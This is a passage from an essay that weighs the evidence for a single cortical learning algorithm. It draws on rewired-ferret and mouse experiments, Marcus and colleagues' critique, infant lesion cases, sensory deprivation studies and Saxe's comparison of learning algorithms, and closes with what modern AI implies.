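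The ferret results fit this account about as well as they fit learning. Sharply tuned cells in an untidy map might well result from an innate visual program running in tissue with auditory connections, or from a learning algorithm. The ferret results therefore do not rule out the objection, and settling it would require tests of the proposed trigger.

### Looking alike and computing alike

Mountcastle's argument began from the observation that all parts of the neocortex look similar. Pinker answers that the pits on a compact disc look the same under a microscope whatever music is on it. In the brain, the detailed pattern of connections is what matters, and a general resemblance between areas does not reveal it.

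Byrnes has replied to a similar worry from a reader. He argues that even if areas with very different algorithms looked alike when they first diverged, evolution would have had millions of years to adapt each one to its task, so the differences should be obvious by now. Pinker's compact disc example also fits the single-algorithm view, because one player can read every disc. A cortex that ran one algorithm everywhere and had learned different things in different places would look just as uniform as one with different innate circuits.

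Other critics say that the areas do not look all that similar. The psychologist Gary Marcus and two colleagues published a commentary in *Science* questioning the search for a single "canonical" cortical circuit. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, point out that after nearly four decades researchers still did not agree on whether such a circuit exists. In a companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, they list differences between areas:

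- The most common type of inhibitory cell in V1 is not the most common type in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead involved in planning.
- The main excitatory cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines (the small projections that receive signals) as those in the primary visual areas.
- In the motor cortex the strongest local connections run from the upper layers down to layer 5, whereas sensory areas have prominent connections running upwards.
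- Some synapses in the frontal cortex grow briefly stronger with repeated use, while most excitatory synapses in the cortex grow weaker.

Marcus and colleagues propose that the cortex contains a varied set of basic computations, like the instructions built into a microprocessor. Their list, which they call a preliminary guess, includes rapid classification in the visual system, working memory in the prefrontal cortex, and the sequencing of events in language and motor areas. It also includes variable binding, which means linking a placeholder, such as the subject of a sentence, to whatever fills it at the time. Some computations, such as adjusting the strength of signals, occur in many areas. They suggest that cells of the same shape might carry different molecular tags and follow different rules for forming synapses, so that circuits that look alike would compute different things.

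Byrnes treats such differences as settings of one algorithm. This is reasonable for the proportions of cell types, but a hypothesis that can count any difference as a setting is hard to refute. By Byrnes's own standard, a researcher who understood one area of the cortex in detail should be well on the way to understanding every other. That could prove false, but nobody can test it until someone understands one area that well. For now, the anatomical differences weaken the argument from appearance but do not show that there is more than one algorithm.

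In a 2020 post, Byrnes also went through the list of computations and argued that a single algorithm that builds and combines predictive models could account for nearly all of them. To understand "You jump", for example, the cortex would combine a model of "you" that predicts a noun, a model of "jump" that predicts a verb, and a model of sentences in which a noun comes before a verb. Byrnes now warns readers that he wrote the post early in his study of neuroscience and that it contains mistakes and confusions. He still believes in cortical uniformity, but the post does not reliably answer Marcus and colleagues, whose challenge remains open.

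The cortex's range of abilities is no longer a good reason to think that it must use many different algorithms, whether or not it does. Neural networks were much weaker when critics made this argument. Pinker wrote in 2002 that generic networks were too weak to understand a sentence. In a talk at MIT, *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, Marcus (2014) described networks that learned to copy even binary numbers but failed on odd ones, because their training examples all ended in 0. He said that such systems were still "nowhere" in understanding natural language. Large neural networks now converse, write software and prove difficult theorems, and engineers use the same basic design for images and for controlling robots.

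### Beyond the primary areas

In the MIT talk, Marcus included Sur's work among the reasons to take a single circuit seriously, because it shows that auditory and visual cortex have something in common. But he called the usual retelling "kind of sloppy", because Sur's team did not connect the eye to A1 by hand. The axons grew into the MGN on their own, which Marcus and colleagues attribute partly to molecular cues that visual and auditory areas share. They argue that the same cues might not work if someone tried to direct visual input to the prefrontal cortex.

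They also stress that all the successful experiments involved primary sensory areas, which might share a method of recognizing patterns that other areas lack. In 2014 they knew of no published report of anyone successfully sending visual input to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex. They take this as indirect evidence that areas are not generally interchangeable, but the evidence is weak because researchers may not have tried. When a reader asked Cannell in 2015 whether anyone had seen cortex rewired for a drastically different purpose, such as motor cortex receiving sensory input, Cannell could not recall a specific case.

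Dean and colleagues, then at Google, are more sympathetic to a single algorithm but limit their conclusion in a similar way. In their abstract, they give a qualified yes to the question of whether one algorithm is at work across the cortex. In their discussion, they find "some evidence" for this in the primary areas for hearing, sight, touch and movement, but call it "premature to generalize" further. The prefrontal cortex seems to organize actions into sequences and nested goals, which would probably require more sophisticated inference than the algorithms proposed for the senses. Dean and colleagues allow that the primary areas might turn out to have the same ability.

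A 2011 study by Andrew Saxe, Andrew Ng and others tested several learning algorithms as models of the primary sensory areas. The algorithms gave similar results, and none was clearly the best. This makes it more plausible that one procedure could serve several senses. But it also means researchers cannot tell from V1-like cells in A1 which procedure produced them, and two areas could develop similar cells through different procedures.

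The most damaging objection to the argument from the ferrets is that the experiments only involved primary areas, and neither Cannell nor Byrnes has an experiment that answers it. In the same discussion, Cannell said that different parts of the brain were far more likely to use different learning rules than to contain innate abilities. If different parts of the cortex also use different learning rules, the cortex could still be a learning system, but it would not have a single learning algorithm.

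### Fixed locations and lasting injuries

Another reader of Cannell's article asked why each function appears in much the same place in different people, and even in different species, if the cortex is general-purpose. In artificial networks, by contrast, the units that perform a given function vary with the random starting settings. The brain's two halves are also largely symmetrical, yet language usually depends more on the left.

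Cannell replied that V1 becomes visual because it is closest to the visual input, and that every function has a place where it needs the least wiring. The reader objected that the eyes are at the front of the head and V1 is at the back. Cannell answered that visual signals first pass through the thalamus, in the middle of the brain, so moving V1 forward would not help.

Byrnes's innate wiring plan is a simpler explanation for why cortical functions appear in consistent locations. If genes send the same inputs to the same places in every member of a species, one learning algorithm will produce the same layout each time. The ferret experiments support this, because vision appeared in a new place when surgeons rerouted the signals. Consistent location is therefore poor evidence for innate circuits, although the left-sided bias for language would need some further innate difference between the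 hemispheres.

Lasting injuries are harder to explain. The same reader asked why, if the cortex is general-purpose, another area does not take over the work of a damaged one. Cannell answered that this often happens, as when people recover from strokes, and that damage also destroys whatever the area has learned. That loss of learning could explain why an adult loses an ability, but not why someone injured as a newborn never acquires it.

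Pinker describes several such cases. One boy had meningitis when he was a day old, which damaged the visual cortex and the underside of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain. At 16 he had normal verbal intelligence but could not recognize faces, even those of the cast of a television show he had watched for an hour a day for a year and a half. Another boy lost the usual language areas and their counterparts in the right hemisphere when he was ten days old, and had permanent difficulty speaking and understanding language. Two people whose prefrontal cortex was damaged at three and fifteen months grew up with average IQs but behaved badly and had trouble with simple moral problems.

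Byrnes wrote in 2019 that people who lose parts of the neocortex early enough in infancy often recover fully, which he took as a sign that the neocortex's abilities come mostly from learning. Makin and Krakauer, however, report that most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities. Some do acquire normal language after damage to the left hemisphere, but they use the matching areas on the right, which already contribute to language in healthy people.

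These cases are strong evidence against the idea that any healthy piece of cortex can take over any job, but weaker evidence against a single learning algorithm. The boy who could not recognize faces may have lost an innate face circuit, or he may have lost the only tissue connected to receive the signals needed to learn about faces.

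## The evidence on the points in dispute

### Does input shape a circuit or trigger one?

Pinker and Zhu both suggested that visual signals might switch on a circuit that the genes already specify. If so, much of V1's structure should appear in animals that have never seen, and to some extent it does. Leonard White, David Coppola and David Fitzpatrick reported in 2001 that ferrets raised in darkness still develop orientation maps, although their cells never become as sharply tuned as those of ferrets raised in the light. Ferrets that saw only blurred light through closed eyelids did worse than those that saw nothing.

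The visual system stays active in darkness, however, because the retina's spontaneous waves continue without light. In 1993 Barbara Chapman and Michael Stryker reported that when they used a drug to block electrical activity in the visual cortex of young ferrets, the cells' orientation tuning failed to mature. V1 can therefore develop considerably without sight, but it needs electrical activity to do so. The same may be true of rewired A1. A ferret's eyes stay shut for about a month after birth, so the retinal waves could have shaped the auditory cortex well before the animal saw any edges. Raising rewired ferrets in darkness would show how much sight itself contributed.

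Two 1999 studies by Pallas and colleagues bear on whether A1 simply put its existing circuits to a new use. One examined the horizontal connections within A1, and the other examined the callosal connections, which link the auditory areas of the two hemispheres. Visual input had altered both, while the projection from the thalamus to the cortex stayed much the same. The callosal connections covered less of A1 than usual and formed a different pattern. In deafened ferrets they stayed widespread, as they are in very young animals, so the loss of sound cannot explain the change in the rewired ferrets. These results count against the idea that A1 kept its old wiring, but they do not exclude a triggered program, which could also specify new connections.

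The kittens raised among stripes are better evidence that visual input can instruct cortical development, because a fixed program that any visual signal could start would not produce a different result for each kind of stripe. But V1 can largely form its map without vision, and the stripes only adjust it, so the experiments do not show that experience creates the map.

Some visual circuits can form without neural activity. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, studied the optomotor response of larval zebrafish, which swim in the direction of a moving pattern. Raising the fish in darkness had no effect on the response. The researchers then raised fish in an anaesthetic that stops neurons from firing. After the researchers washed it out, the fish could swim and chose the correct direction 75 to 90 per cent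 of the time.

This shows that genes can specify a working visual circuit in detail, but it is weak evidence about the cortex. Zebrafish have no neocortex, and the optomotor response is the kind of reflex that Byrnes already attributes to innate circuits. According to *Functional Integration of Newborn Neurons in the Zebrafish Optic Tectum*, genetically programmed wiring is also more common in lower vertebrates than in mammals. Even in zebrafish, new neurons in the optic tectum, the main visual centre of a fish's brain, do not form working connections with nearby older neurons if researchers remove the eyes first.

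### What stayed auditory

In the rewired ferrets, the thalamus kept much of its auditory structure. Angelucci and colleagues reported in 1997 that retinal axons first spread diffusely through the MGN and then drew back into separate clusters for each eye, much as they do in the LGN. But the auditory tissue determined the form of the clusters, which matched the branching dendrites of MGN cells in shape, size and orientation. These dendrites lie in thin sheets. The MGN never developed the separate layers of cells for each eye that a ferret's LGN has.

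Sur's laboratory later moved to mice, whose genes are easier to manipulate. In a doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Constraints on Cross-modal Plasticity*, Ellsworth (2004) examined ephrins, proteins that repel certain growing axons. The LGN and the MGN have similar gradients of ephrins, and in both, axons from the eye on the same side of the head avoid the end with the most ephrin. In mice without two of these proteins, the axons spread more widely in both places, though axons from the two eyes still stayed separate. Part of the order in the rewired pathway therefore comes from chemical cues that the visual and auditory thalamus share. This supports Marcus and colleagues' suspicion that rewiring works partly because the two targets are alike. These cues may also help form the map of visual space in rewired A1, which Sur had attributed to coinciding activity.

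Ellsworth also tested whether visual input gives the MGN the gene activity of an LGN. The experiment compared rewired MGN tissue with normal tissue from both nuclei, and was done twice with seven to ten animals each time. Rewiring at least halved the activity of 80 genes and at least doubled that of 60. Many of these genes affect how easily axons can grow, so the damaged MGN may have become easier for axons in general to grow into. Only one of the genes that normally distinguish the two nuclei clearly changed to an LGN-like level, and a few others shifted partway toward it.

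The rewired tissue came from five-day-old mice and the normal tissue from newborns, so some of the 140 changes may reflect age or injury. Five days may also be too short for visual input to have its full effect. Still, the result counts against a simple version of the trigger hypothesis, because visual signals had not switched on a visual genetic program in the thalamus by this age. The result does not show whether such a program ran in the cortex, and Pinker's argument depends on it running there.

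A behavioural experiment produced a more surprising sign of the pathway's original auditory identity. Mice quickly learn to fear a sound that comes before a shock but need more training to fear a light. The auditory thalamus connects directly to the lateral amygdala, which is involved in learning fear, whereas the visual thalamus reaches it mainly by indirect routes. In *Acceleration of visually cued conditioned fear through the auditory pathway*, Newton, Ellsworth and colleagues tested whether mice would learn to fear a light more quickly if its signals travelled through the auditory thalamus.

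The surgery differed from the ferret version. The team destroyed only the inferior colliculus, on both sides, in ten newborn mice, and operated on ten others without making a lesion. They left the superior colliculus intact because removing it sends extra retinal axons to the lateral posterior nucleus, which has its own connections to the amygdala. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* reports that such damage quadruples the number of retinal synapses in that nucleus in hamsters.

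As adults, the mice received three pairings of a five-second cue with a mild foot shock. Two days later the researchers presented the cue in a different chamber and measured how long each mouse froze. Ellsworth's thesis gives the results:

| Group and cue | Froze to the cue after one session | Froze to the cue after three sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mice, sound | yes | yes |
| Rewired mice, sound | yes | yes |
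| Normal mice, light | no | yes |
| Rewired mice, light | yes | yes |

After one session, the light activated the lateral amygdala in rewired mice but not in normal ones. Five mice without a superior colliculus did not learn quickly. They had extra visual input to the lateral posterior nucleus but none to the MGN, so the rewired mice's faster learning seems to come from the MGN.

In this respect light acted like sound, whereas von Melchner's ferrets had classified light as light. The two results are compatible because the mice never had to identify which sense the cue belonged to. Their fast learning probably also depended on the shortcut from the thalamus to the amygdala, which bypasses the cortex. Ellsworth suggests that visual input reshapes later stages of a pathway only where development puts them under pressure to change. The experiment is good evidence that a signal's destination affects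 what an animal does with it, and that an innate connection can survive a change of input. Byrnes would expect both findings of the steering subsystem, but they don't show how the cortex learns.

Auditory function can also survive in A1 itself. Yu-Ting Mao and Pallas reported in 2012 on ferrets whose auditory thalamus had lost only part of its normal input, so both sound and vision reached the auditory cortex. Many cells there still responded to particular pitches, but they needed louder sounds, responded to a wider range of pitches, and formed a less orderly pitch map. Ferrets that lost auditory input without gaining retinal axons had sharp tuning and an orderly map, so the damage came from the visual input. The cortex may also have resisted the visual input. Inhibition usually falls in areas that lose input, but *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory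 Cortical Areas* describes an increase. In these animals the two senses shared A1 and hearing got worse, so A1 did not simply become visual.

### Beyond the ferrets

Similar results have been found in other mammals, in one case without surgery. *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* reports that in blind mole rats, axons from the inferior colliculus grow into the LGN, which is almost the reverse of the ferret operation. *Short-Term Visual Deprivation, Tactile Acuity, and Haptic Solid Shape Discrimination* reports that Kahn and Krubitzer removed the eyes of opossums four days after birth and found that in adulthood the cells in what would have been V1 responded to touch, sound or both. All of this evidence concerns the primary sensory areas, and a response to a new sense does not show that the animal uses it.

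Makin and Krakauer call a cortical area reorganized only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and contributes to behaviour by doing so. They argue that the usual examples from blind and deaf subjects do not meet this standard. In their view, losing a sense only strengthens inputs that were already present.

The best-known example is the activity in blind people's visual cortex when they read Braille. This activity could be a side effect, so researchers tried to disrupt it with magnetic pulses through the skull. Pulses over the back of the head doubled blind readers' Braille errors. Makin and Krakauer are suspicious of this result because pulses over the part of the touch cortex that serves the reading hand did less harm. In a later experiment, pulses over V1 also impaired the processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have had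 little to do with touch. The effects of repeated pulses also spread beyond their target, which makes them hard to attribute to V1.

The higher visual areas respond more reliably to other senses than V1 does, and they tend to respond to the same kinds of things as they do in vision. An area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they recognize body parts by touch. Sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch activate the area that normally responds to written words. In one study, sounds associated with different categories of objects evoked patterns of activity in the visual cortex of blind people that resembled the patterns pictures evoked in sighted people. The sounds also evoked a weaker version of these patterns in sighted people.

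An opposing account holds that the young cortex is "cognitively pluripotent", meaning that a region can take on many functions depending on the information it receives. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* proposes that without signals from the LGN, input from networks for higher thought could dominate the developing visual cortex and lead it to take on some of their functions. Several studies have linked V1 activity in blind people to language, number and memory. If V1 does perform such functions, this would be much stronger evidence for a general cortical algorithm than the ferret experiments, because parsing a sentence differs more from seeing than hearing does. Makin and Krakauer reply that these studies have too many confounds to establish that V1 performs them.

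A more recent version of the pluripotent account gives a larger role to long-range connections present at birth, which limit the information each region can receive. This narrows the disagreement. If an area for bodies is already connected to areas that control movement, a general learning algorithm might learn about bodies there whether the information came from the eyes or the hands. So when an area keeps the same subject despite a change in the sense that supplies it, that is good evidence for innate connections, but it does not show that the area has its own innate algorithm.

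Children who have had dense cataracts from birth are harder for the pluripotent account to explain. Surgeons have restored sight to some as old as 12, who could see something immediately and experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. If other functions had taken over their visual cortex, these children should have needed time to regain it for vision before they could see. However, some light may have passed through the cataracts, giving the visual cortex years of practice with crude input. Makin and Krakauer think the zebrafish study answers this objection, but zebrafish have no neocortex, so the study cannot show what a child's visual cortex learned from blurred light.

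Experiments on deaf cats allow a direct comparison with rewired A1, because researchers can cool a small area of cortex until it stops working and then warm it again. In one study, three deaf cats were better than three hearing cats at only two visual tasks, locating things at the edge of vision and detecting motion. Cooling an auditory area normally used to locate sounds made the deaf cats about as good as hearing cats at the first task, and cooling a different auditory area did the same for the second. Cooling A1 did not affect their vision, whereas the rewired ferrets could not use their new visual pathway without A1. The obvious difference is that surgery had given the ferrets' A1 a strong visual input through the thalamus, and deafness alone did not do this for the cats.

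Makin and Krakauer conclude from the evidence on cats that primary areas are much less open to other senses than higher areas. Deaf ferrets do not fit this generalization so well. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, deafened three young ferrets and later recorded from 132 cells in the core auditory cortex, which includes A1. Touch activated 72 per cent of the cells, compared with 1 per cent in ferrets that could hear, so deafness can greatly change how a primary area responds. The sources of input to the area were essentially unchanged, which supports Makin and Krakauer's view that existing connections can become stronger without any rewiring.

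A1 receives direct projections from visual areas in rodents and ferrets but not in cats or monkeys, according to *Reorganization of the Connectivity of Cortical Field DZ in Congenitally Deaf Cat*. Ferret A1 may therefore be unusually well prepared to process visual signals. Any such input must normally be weak, since Sharma and colleagues found no visual response in normal A1, but it is still a reason for caution in applying the ferret results to primates.

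### Many algorithms, the same edge detectors

Saxe and colleagues got similar results from different algorithms in 2011, so it is hard to tell which algorithm produced the V1-like cells in rewired A1. The researchers gave five learning algorithms unlabelled samples of natural images, sounds and touch. Each algorithm had to find features that described the data well, but the algorithms defined a good description differently.

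In sparse coding, for example, the algorithm tries to rebuild each small patch of an image, x, by adding together features φᵢ in amounts aᵢ. It looks for the features and amounts that minimize

‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch. The second penalizes the use of many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. K-means, a much cruder method, sorts the patches into groups and represents each group by its average, rather than adding features together. Independent component analysis looks for features whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible.

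Several learning algorithms that perform different computations all produce detectors for edges at particular angles when trained on suitably prepared images. Edges are so common in natural images that almost any procedure for describing the images efficiently will find them. The same algorithms also reproduced some of the changes that experimenters had seen in animals raised with unusual sights or sounds.

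Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that A1 and V1 share an algorithm and that they use different ones. If edge detectors would appear in rewired A1 90 per cent of the time with a shared algorithm and 80 per cent of the time with different ones, finding them should raise that person's confidence in a shared algorithm from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8). If different algorithms produced edge detectors only 10 per cent of the time, the same finding would raise it to 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the work of Saxe and colleagues suggests that the first case is closer to reality.

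Saxe and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion, suggesting that the primary sensory areas might all use a qualitatively similar algorithm, since each algorithm worked for several senses. To test this, neuroscientists would need to compare how synapses change in A1 and V1, or find inputs from which the candidate algorithms learn different things.

### What present AI adds

When Hawkins and Cannell wrote about the ferrets, no machine had come close to general intelligence, so the brain was the main evidence that one learning procedure could produce it. That is no longer the case. In late 2026, large neural networks complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, do a growing share of AI research, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Engineers trained these networks to predict text and other data, then rewarded them for succeeding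 at tasks, rather than programming each ability separately. In both stages, a general procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to improve its performance.

People still disagree about how much today's AI systems lack, especially in open-ended work where success is hard to check. But the evidence about whether general learning methods can reach AGI now comes mainly from those systems. If rewired A1 turned out to have merely switched on an innate visual program, today's models would be just as capable, and forecasters would have little reason to change their estimates of AGI.

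The success of AI does not show that the cortex works in the same way, because very different learning systems can acquire the same ability, as K-means and sparse coding do when they both find edges. Most large language models repeat one basic layer design many times, which shows that a uniform structure can support very different abilities. This design is similar to Mountcastle's picture of the neocortex. But engineers train the models with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to match, and neuroscientists have not established that the cortex does anything equivalent. The models also read far more text than any person could, and they begin with random connection strengths, whereas the cortex begins with an innate plan of long-range connections.
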